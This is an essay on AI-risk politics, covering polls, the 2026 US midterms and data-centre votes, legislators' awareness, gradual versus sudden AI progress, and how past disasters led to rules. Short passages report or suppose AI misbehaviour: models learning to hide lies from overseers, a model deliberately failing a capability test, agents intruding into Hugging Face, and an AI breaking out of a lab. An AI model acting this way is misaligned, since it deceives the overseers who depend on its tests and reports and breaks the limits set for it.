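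The largest difference is that people expect benefits from AI. A levee costs money but prevents a flood that nobody wants, while slowing AI could delay things people do want. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), many Americans thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Governments also seem to have become more hopeful. A Lawfare article describes rising optimism about AI in international talks and warns against abandoning cooperation on the risks.

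Competition between countries over AI also differs from free-riding on asteroid defence. A country that restrains its AI companies may fear that a rival will pull ahead and use the advantage against it. Most respondents in the CBS News poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and Trump has opposed a slowdown for this reason. Even if both countries would be safer slowing down together, each has a reason not to go first. A rich country might pay for the whole asteroid defence itself, but doing the same for AI wouldn't solve this problem.

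Finally, the direct costs of restraint would fall on a handful of very rich firms. By Mancur Olson's logic, they should find it even easier to organise than the 200 landowners on the floodplain, and they can spend far more on lobbying and elections. An expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

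Yet a few rich firms can also be a convenient target, because politicians can regulate them without raising anyone's taxes and the public doesn't trust the firms much. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. In a survey by Gallup (2026), only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. It is less clear whom voters would reward for acting. When Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president.

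### What people say when someone asks them

Surveys have found widespread concern about AI since at least 2023, even though people tend to show little concern about other dangers they have never experienced.

| Poll | Sample | What people were deciding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 18–21, 2023, in Axios | 1,001 American voters | Whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | 86% believed it could |
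| Gallup, 2025, in BetaNews | American adults | Whether AI is "just the latest" in a long line of advances, or "very different" and a threat to humans and society | 49% chose each answer |
| Fox News, December 12–15, 2025, in Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Whether to develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China | 8 in 10 preferred care, 2 in 10 speed |
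| YouGov, September 16–18, 2026, in CBS News | 2,051 American adults | Whether they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people | Most did, and even more worried about people using AI to harm others |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | American adults | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
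| Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | American adults from a standing panel | How high the risk is that the growth of AI leads to human extinction | 33% said high |

These figures don't form a trend, because the questions differ so much. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million can truthfully say that AI "could" cause one, and this may explain much of the gap between 86% and 33%. The sponsor also matters, since the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2023 poll, favours caution about AI.

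Some of the answers also don't show what respondents would give up, because people could call every goal important. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. The question about speed is somewhat better, and the answers differed by party. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

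Fox News has repeated the same question, so its results are better evidence of a change. In its polls, 56% of registered voters were concerned about AI in 2023, 63% in December 2025 and 66% in June 2026, a steady but modest rise of ten points in about three years.

A reported fall in concern about loss of control, from 67% to 36% in two years, is not good evidence that the public has stopped worrying. Campaigners have credited the finding to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single survey can't measure a two-year change, so the earlier figure must have come from another source, which may have used different wording or covered a different country. The foundation's announcement, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), doesn't list the fall among its main findings. Trippenbach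 and colleagues, using the same survey, put concern at around 60% and describe it as "holding steady".

Fewer Americans see a high risk of catastrophe from AI than of more familiar harms. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs and 54% of it increasing inequality. A third saw a high risk of it causing human extinction, which is still a large share for such an extreme outcome. Democrats were more likely to see this risk as high (40%) than Republicans (24%).

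Jonathan Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about unprecedented catastrophes. These polls don't clearly support him on AI, since much of the public expresses alarm when asked. His theory fits better with how people rank AI against the other problems they face. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

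### Which dangers make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which arguments might move people from worry to action. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18 (three on each of six themes), and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and about children did best. Existential risk was the least compelling theme overall and ranked last or second to last among most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

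They explain the poor result for extinction with three habits of mind. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their lives. The test didn't check these explanations, and it measured which messages people preferred without asking them to act. A British trial of 3,467 adults by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 got a similar result. Of the harms tested, extinction motivated people least and environmental damage motivated them most.

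The result for weapons is evidence that people are not indifferent to every catastrophic risk. An AI-assisted biological attack could kill as many people as an AI system that escapes control, but voters already know what a weapon is and what a government might do about one. They have nothing as familiar to compare with an AI takeover.

Some critics of extinction warnings worry instead that the subject gets too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A campaign against catastrophe could do harm, even with a correct argument, if it makes people forget about biased algorithms, fake images and lost jobs.

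Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

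Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more likely to believe that AI could cause one. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rise was less certain when the third experiment used a ten-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment belief that AI could cause them rose by 0.18. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

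One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, the rating moved slightly in the opposite direction, but that could easily be chance.

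These are good experiments, but they measured opinions immediately after people read a few headlines. People can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills at once. Catastrophic risk might still crowd out present harms in committee schedules or newspaper coverage, which a survey of individuals couldn't detect.

### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections of November 2026. AI played a larger part in the campaign than ever before, mainly through data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Large majorities, both nationally and in every close Senate race, opposed having one built in their community.

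Other polls seem to show the opposite. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that opposes most restrictions on AI, cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which under 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked the subject 10th out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. It came last in several NBC exit polls, behind the cost of living and corruption.

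The wording of the questions explains most of the difference. The CBS exit poll let voters name any number of issues as major factors, while the *Times* and Siena asked for only one. When voters had to pick one, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News exit-poll figures (2026). About nine in ten called the cost of living a major factor. As with levees, voters can sincerely hold an opinion without it deciding their vote. A CBS News analysis (2026) of how Democrats won attributes the result to inflation, household finances and disapproval of Trump, and doesn't mention AI.

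AI may have mattered more in some races. In Ohio, 55% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and the Cato Institute gives similar figures for Texas (57%) and Mississippi (53%). Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown, won with the support of people who opposed local data centres. He also led among voters who rated the economy badly, many of whom probably opposed local data centres too. Nationally, most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed data centres and still voted Republican. The exit polls therefore don't show that the issue changed many votes.

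Voters expressed their opposition more directly in local ballot measures. Most measures to restrict data centres passed, and the Cato Institute notes that 21 of those were in Ohio. Some banned or paused construction, while others required approval or changed zoning rules. The results resemble those of ballot measures on flood prevention, though they don't show how the country as a whole would vote.

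These voters probably weren't trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Moving a data centre to another county does nothing about loss of control, and a ban in Ohio may send the computers to Texas or Malaysia. In the October Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. If people mainly feared what the computers might do, the location would hardly matter. CBS News also found that opponents cared about the environment and resource use.

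Electricity bills are another explanation. In November 2025, Democrats ousted two Republican incumbents from the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that six increases in two years had brought a typical household's Georgia Power bill to about $175 a month. One winner, Peter Hubbard, accused the Republicans of "rubber-stamping" the increases. Voters can see the data centres and their own bills, and they know which officials to blame, though data centres are only one reason electricity costs more. Utilities are also replacing old equipment and protecting the grid from extreme weather.

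Local nuisance doesn't explain all of the opposition, though. A voter who opposes a data centre a thousand miles away won't hear its fans or pay local water bills. CBS News found that opinions about data centres were connected to opinions about AI itself, and in Ohio 58% of voters said AI would hurt society. Some of the opposition probably came from a general dislike of AI that includes fears about jobs, powerful companies and perhaps loss of control. The votes are good evidence that AI's visible harms can influence voters, but poor evidence that voters want rules on catastrophic risk.

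### What legislators know and believe

Legislators could act without waiting for voters if they were worried themselves. The campaign group ControlAI has tested this by talking directly to British parliamentarians about extinction, the subject that did worst with the public. Its team of three persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to publicly back AI safety measures.

This is an impressive result for such a small team, and it suggests that some politicians had been quiet because nobody had made the case to them. But fewer than one in ten members of the two houses of Parliament added their names, and those who accepted a briefing were probably more open to the argument than those who declined. Signing a public statement is also much easier than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

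The head of a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk says that a large majority of the people who organise AI summits or work on AI at bodies such as the United Nations and the European Commission have never had a serious conversation about the risk. He also estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums fall below the lowest level on his scale of awareness. These are one person's impressions, and he has an interest in finding that such conversations are needed, because his organisation exists to hold them. He concedes that some officials have heard the argument and rejected it.

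His count for the United States is easier to check. By mid-2026, he says, 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In early 2023, only a handful had. Public remarks don't reveal private beliefs, and a member may stay silent because the subject sounds eccentric or because voters haven't asked about it. Members who stay silent for the second reason could be repeating the mistake that state legislators made about voters and disaster preparedness.

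Officials who know more about the danger don't necessarily do more about it. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national-security leaders before the AI agent incidents of summer 2026. Of those surveyed, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. One respondent nevertheless expected that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. The respondents were security specialists, not legislators, but their answers show that people can take a danger seriously and still expect their government to accept it.

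### The same failure as with pandemics, or a different one?

The case that governments are repeating an old failure with AI is strongest for DNA screening, which would help against both AI misuse and pandemics. Several companies make DNA to order for laboratories. If they screened every order for dangerous sequences, they could stop someone from assembling a deadly virus, including one designed with the help of AI. Experts have recommended this for years, many of the companies support it, and the American government's own AI Action Plan mentions it. But as of mid-2026, federal law didn't require it.

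That delay fits the causes familiar from flood prevention. There has been no recent attack of this kind, few voters know about the proposal, and Congress has more urgent business. Neither China nor the profits of AI companies can explain the delay. Screening wouldn't slow the development of AI or deprive patients of new medicines. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, the neglect is also more serious for AI than for pandemics. Assuming rapid progress, they attribute about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

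The argument that AI poses a different problem is strongest for measures that would restrain AI development itself, such as a slowdown or strict licensing. Trump rejected the warnings because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that restraint would help China, not because he forgot them. Many voters who want AI to develop more slowly also want the United States to stay ahead. Pandemic prevention rarely involves such a trade-off. Governments may resent paying for vaccine research, but they don't fear that it will help a rival get ahead.

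The experts' disagreement matters more here too. A minister who doubts that AI could kill millions can still justify screening DNA orders, because it is cheap and helps against ordinary terrorists. But the minister could justify giving up years of economic growth only by accepting that the probability of catastrophe is fairly high. Telling voters and legislators more about the danger would probably help with cheap precautions, as it did when researchers told people how much disaster preparation could save. It would do much less to persuade a government to slow down its own companies if that government doubts the danger or expects its rivals to carry on.

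## Do people notice sudden jumps more than steady progress?

If arguments about AI risk do little to persuade a doubtful government, a sudden, visible advance might do more. This assumes that people pay more attention to a change when it happens in one step than when it is spread over several years. The best evidence for this comes from research on climate change.

### The lake that stopped freezing

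Suppose a town's winters warm by a twentieth of a degree a year. Nobody can feel a difference that small, and ordinary variation between winters hides it. But because water freezes at a fixed temperature, the same slow warming can turn a lake that froze almost every winter into one that hardly ever does, and people who skate on it will notice.

*Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference affects how serious the warming seems. The researchers recruited 799 Americans online, told them about a fictional town with a skating lake, and showed each of them one graph covering 1939 to 2019. Some saw each winter's average temperature, while others saw only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers made 18 pairs of graphs, and the two graphs in each pair showed equally strong trends. They later ran a similar experiment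 with 247 people, using records from five real lakes.

| Average rating out of 10 | Fictional town: saw temperatures | Fictional town: saw whether the lake froze | Real lakes: saw temperatures | Real lakes: saw whether the lake froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in how often the lake freezes | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

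For the fictional town, people who saw the lake record rated the impact about 0.4 standard deviations higher than people who saw the temperatures. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the lake record would give the higher rating about six times in ten. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though they hadn't seen the temperatures. The gap in perceived impact remained when the temperature graph included a trend line, so failing to notice the trend doesn't fully explain it.

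Liu and colleagues think the lake record creates an illusion of a sudden shift. In another experiment, 398 people saw either the lake record or a graph of temperatures. The trend was gradual in both, but 73% of those who saw the lake record said it contained a point of abrupt change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who thought they had seen an abrupt change rated the impact of climate change higher.

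A statistical model built to detect abrupt changes made the same mistake. Temperatures vary widely from year to year, so a slow rise can look like normal variation around an average. In a yes-or-no record of freezing, a long run of frozen winters followed by mostly unfrozen ones looks as if the odds of freezing changed in a particular year.

Part of the effect may be emotional, since an unfrozen lake means no skating. The researchers checked this by relabelling the same records as winters above or below 29°F. The labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but little when it was obvious. A bigger limitation is that participants saw eighty years of data at once and spent about two minutes on it. They also rated how serious the change was without being asked to pay for anything or vote on it.

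### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Even if a jump gets attention, people may soon stop talking about it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long people keep remarking on unusual weather. From 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, they counted those about weather in each county and week. They compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year.

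People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but the increase was smaller where the same unusual weather had kept returning. After about five years in a row of unusual cold, people no longer commented on it. They seemed to get used to unusual heat even faster, though the estimates for heat are less precise. People appeared to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

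People might have stopped commenting on the weather because they had bought air conditioners and warmer coats. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts gloomier even after five to ten years of exposure, so people were still suffering from the weather after they had stopped mentioning it.

Expectations adjust so fast that even severe warming might never seem very strange. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to climate projections that assume very high emissions. Under those projections, the average year this century would seem only slightly warm to Americans compared with what they had come to expect, and about a quarter of years would seem cool.

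They warn that their results cover only average temperatures and that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires as easily. But three years after Katrina, few New Orleans voters called hurricane protection their top concern, which is a reason to doubt that acute disasters are much of an exception.

### What carries over to AI

Both findings could plausibly apply to AI, but there is little direct evidence that they do. One difference is that a lake that stops freezing is a loss, whereas people could notice a leap in AI and welcome it.

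It is also hard to say how quickly people would get used to AI progress. If they judge what is normal from experience at least two years old, as they seem to with weather, every new model should surprise them, because AI changes so much in two years. A slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they expected, which would be consistent with this. But the last week of January comes only once a year, so people experience unusual weather in that week only five times in five years. Someone who uses a chatbot at work can use a new ability more than five times in a morning, and may take it for granted within a month.

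People also feel the temperature whether they want to or not, but they learn what an AI model can do only if someone gives it a hard enough task. A person who uses a chatbot for recipes cannot tell that the latest version is much better at finding security flaws.

### Sudden progress and suddenly visible progress

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score on that index has risen fairly evenly since 2024, by about 14 points a year. Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, and the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under comparable conditions.

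Steady progress can produce a leap like this when a test's puzzles all require similar levels of ability. If the easiest puzzle requires an ability of 150 on the index and the hardest requires 157, a model just below 150 scores zero. At 14 points a year, the best model reaches 157 six months later and solves every puzzle. Real tests are less tidy, and a company can also raise its score by training a model on similar puzzles, which may not improve the model at anything else. Still, someone who followed only ARC-AGI-3 would think AI had been transformed over the summer, even though progress on the index was ordinary for a half-year.

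Most voters follow neither sudden jumps nor steady progress in AI. What they notice depends more on how an advance reaches them, and free access probably does the most to get their attention. OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, and software developers could already pay to use similar models. The main change when ChatGPT launched that November was that anyone could talk to one on a web page for free. To the public this looked like a huge jump, although the underlying technology had improved much less.

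A famous threshold can also make progress visible. A computer beating the world chess champion makes headlines in a way that a ten-point improvement on a technical test does not. Official action can have a similar effect. After the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, people who had never used either could infer that officials took the models' abilities seriously.

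Companies can also hide an advance by keeping it inside the laboratory. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't announce it until March 2023. By then, some people had been talking to it for weeks through Microsoft's Bing chatbot without official confirmation that it was GPT-4. Delays like this matter more if companies use their best models to build better ones, because AI could then improve several times before outsiders see any of it. A government that waits for a visible jump therefore lets companies' release schedules influence when it acts.

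### What people conclude when they meet AI directly

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, in which one group would see a sudden leap in AI's abilities, another would see the same progress in small steps, and both would then answer questions about risk and regulation. In the nearest studies, people got some experience of AI or information about it and then gave their opinions.

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. Using generative AI improved people's attitude to the technology and didn't make them feel more at risk. This suggests that use itself can make people more favourable to AI, which the Gallup poll didn't establish.

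The same people nevertheless became more supportive of progressive social policy. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) says earlier research on automation found that people demand more help from government when they think a machine might take their job. In the British experiment, demand for help rose without that fear. Seeing what AI can do may therefore change what people want from government even if it doesn't frighten them, though unemployment benefits are very different from rules on frontier models.

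Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv found that experience had less effect. They followed more than 1,500 workers who took their tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss", according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Weeks later, the experience had barely affected workers' views on whether governments should use AI to make decisions, whereas factual information about the technology shifted them significantly. A more dramatic demonstration might have had a larger effect, since an AI that hands out tasks is hardly alarming.

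There is less evidence on officials. Two Purdue University researchers studied American state legislators in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and concluded that stories about AI's social impact mattered as much to the legislators as expert information (LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). A striking demonstration might affect legislators as a story does, but the researchers didn't test one.

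A jump in ability is most likely to increase support for regulation if people see it as dangerous. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some advanced forms of it. This is a correlation, and people who already favour regulation may be quicker to call AI risky.

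People seem to recognize danger when AI causes harm. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) used focus groups to find out how to talk about AI regulation. The consultants had planned to start with people's current worries and move on to catastrophe. They hadn't expected to need a real case of harm to make catastrophe plausible, but the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a clear difference. Participants also brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. Commercial focus groups are weak evidence because their purpose is to find persuasive messages, but these suggest that voters may respond differently to an AI that has broken into a company than to one that has only become able to.

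### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks it is a mistake to wait for a striking enough event, because none will come. He argues this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

He starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

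Yudkowsky argues that each student was afraid of looking foolish, so each looked calm while checking whether the others were worried. A fire alarm fixes this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky argues that AI progress will only ever produce ambiguous warning signs. When a machine does something that once seemed to require general intelligence, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they thought, as many did about chess after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Experts can't be relied on to settle the matter either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Many AI researchers say they will believe that artificial general intelligence is close when they can see how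 to build it, which would leave very little time to prepare. Yudkowsky also doubts that a government that had ignored a foreseeable danger for years would suddenly become competent when a warning sign appeared.

The arrival of chatbots led some people to disagree with Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no fire alarm for AI. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a forum post, describes Microsoft's chatbot as extremely intelligent and its behaviour as suspicious. The writer volunteered to panic in public, hoping to make it respectable for others to do the same. This rather supports Yudkowsky's claim, because a real fire alarm would make panic respectable without a volunteer.

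*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which convinces people that general intelligence is near, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. It notes that some people saw ChatGPT's release as partly a fire alarm. It suggests that an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, could be another if people had agreed in advance on what the medal would mean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025, but people had not agreed on what this would mean and still disagreed afterwards.

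Others replied in late 2023 that governments didn't need an alarm. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, governments had held hearings and a summit, and the United States had issued an executive order, although AI had done little harm. Companies were releasing each improved model to millions of people, whereas Yudkowsky had once pictured a small team building a dangerous system out of sight. Those who replied expected rules to tighten as the products became more powerful, without any single event to trigger them.

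By late 2026, Yudkowsky seemed to have been too pessimistic about embarrassment. AI company leaders and most Americans were worried about the pace of development, so a politician had little reason to fear looking eccentric for saying the same. But he was right that people would keep disagreeing, since Trump and many AI researchers still didn't want a slowdown. Embarrassment may never have been the main obstacle, because AI developers, unlike people in a smoky room, make money by continuing and worry that rivals will overtake them if they stop.

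### Whether gradual progress gives enough warning

Gradual progress may attract less attention than a sudden jump, but it could be safer because it leaves more time between the first signs of trouble and a disaster. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice dangerous behaviour well before it becomes catastrophic.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, partly agrees. Weaker AI systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, and are easier to correct when they do. He would prefer these warning shots to come early, so that researchers and governments have time to work out what they mean. A rapid increase in capability would leave them much less time.

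But Carlsmith considers it too optimistic to rely on warnings, even if progress is slow, because people may notice a problem and choose an easy remedy that only hides it. If a company penalises a model for lying, for example, the model may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable models should also be better at predicting what people will catch, so visible misbehaviour could become rarer while the underlying problem remains, and people might think they had fixed it. His argument implies that the warning signs of an AI catastrophe, unlike those of a river flood, could fade as it approaches.

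Some companies and governments might also carry on after a clear warning because they doubt the danger or want profit or military advantage. More cautious competitors would then feel pressure to keep up. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet emissions continued. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which should make responding easier.

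Slow progress therefore does little to alarm voters, even though it gives governments time to act. A leap may alarm voters but leave little time. The lake experiments suggest a way to make gradual change more noticeable. The fictional town warmed gradually, but the change looked sudden because the result was recorded as yes or no. Liu and colleagues recommend that climate campaigners define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions instead of describing a slow trend. A government could do something similar for AI by naming dangerous abilities in advance, such as guiding an untrained person through making a virus, and announcing when a model first passes a test for one of them. This would work only if the tests were good, and a model that can recognise a test might deliberately fail it.

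## When do shocks lead to lasting rules?

A shock can draw attention to a danger without changing the law. School shootings dominate American news, but they don't often lead to new laws. In contrast, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act within a year and a half. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites both as evidence that getting attention and changing policy are separate steps.

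### What the theories predict

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He concluded that policy depends on three streams of activity that mostly run independently of one another:

- The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention.
- The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out.
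- The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want and how officials read the national mood.

A policy window opens when a problem has people's attention, a workable proposal exists and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. After a bridge collapse, for example, an inspection law could pass within months if engineers have already drafted one and the governor wants it. If nobody has drafted it, the public may have lost interest by the time a bill is ready. If the governor opposes it, the draft goes unused. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep proposals ready and push them when a window opens.

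John Kingdon used the term "focusing events" loosely for shocks that draw attention to a problem, including disasters, powerful symbols and even a politician's own experience of illness. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term so that he could count and compare events. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a possible future harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract.

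In *After Disaster*, Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His evidence that disasters draw attention is stronger than his evidence that they change law. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most of these events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, which often tried to widen or contain the debate. In a later conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he warned that an event may change no policy at all. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't create new politics by itself.

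Part of the reason is that the chance to pass a rule after a shock doesn't last long. The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem and becomes alarmed, then learns what solving it would cost and loses interest. Birkland points out that this gives opponents of a new rule a reason to stall. An industry that loses the argument in the first month may still block the rule if it can delay the vote until people start to worry about the cost.

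Attention can also attract too many proposals. After a school shooting, supporters and opponents of gun control both flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem, so neither side controls the agenda. Governments may also pass a law that changes little. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programmes, without any assessment of whether those programmes work.

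These theories explain past events better than they predict future ones. If an event leads to a law, one can say that the policy window was open, and if it doesn't, that political conditions were unfavorable. A fair test has to be based on the conditions that existed before the shock.

### Three nuclear accidents

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped and nobody died in the accident, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

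At the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the United States already had a Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the power to license every commercial reactor. After a presidential commission reported on the accident, the regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The power companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. They had good reason to police one another, since a second accident at any plant would have hurt them all.

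No treaty followed the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body for nuclear cooperation, could have hosted negotiations, but the accident had harmed no other country and the Americans could fix their own regulations. The agency did start sending teams to review plants whose governments invited them. In 1984 and 1985 it also published voluntary guidelines on warning neighbouring countries about an accident and on helping in an emergency.

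Those guidelines became important on April 26, 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected the fallout and Sweden demanded an explanation. Radioactive material spread across much of Europe. Within five months, IAEA members adopted two binding conventions. One requires countries to report an accident that could send radiation across a border, and the other sets out how they can ask for and provide help.

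The speed is less surprising given what was already in place. The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA, so the two sides in the Cold War didn't have to agree on a place to meet. The agency employed nuclear specialists and treaty lawyers, and its guidelines gave negotiators a starting point. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had also begun to promote openness.

The two conventions were also fairly easy to accept, because they covered the response to an accident and set no rules for building or running reactors. Countries didn't adopt a binding convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies mainly on members reviewing one another's reports.

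The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents. This time, IAEA members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the 1994 convention that would have strengthened safety requirements, but in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

One explanation is that Fukushima did little harm outside Japan. Another is that the response to Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gap in international law, so there was less left to agree on. We can't tell from these two accidents alone which explanation matters more. At the national level, Fukushima led Japan to replace its nuclear regulator and Germany to decide to close all its reactors, while other countries carried on much as before. Birkland notes that the accident revived debates about nuclear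 power in the United States and Europe, and that countries drew different conclusions from it.

### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Countries have phased out about 98% of the substances it covers, compared with 1990 levels. In the usual short account, scientists found a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica in 1985, people were frightened, and governments banned the chemicals responsible two years later.

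Efforts to protect the ozone layer began years before the discovery of the ozone hole. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The UN Environment Programme then hosted years of talks, and in March 1985 countries signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate but not to cut CFCs. Scientists published the discovery of the hole two months later.

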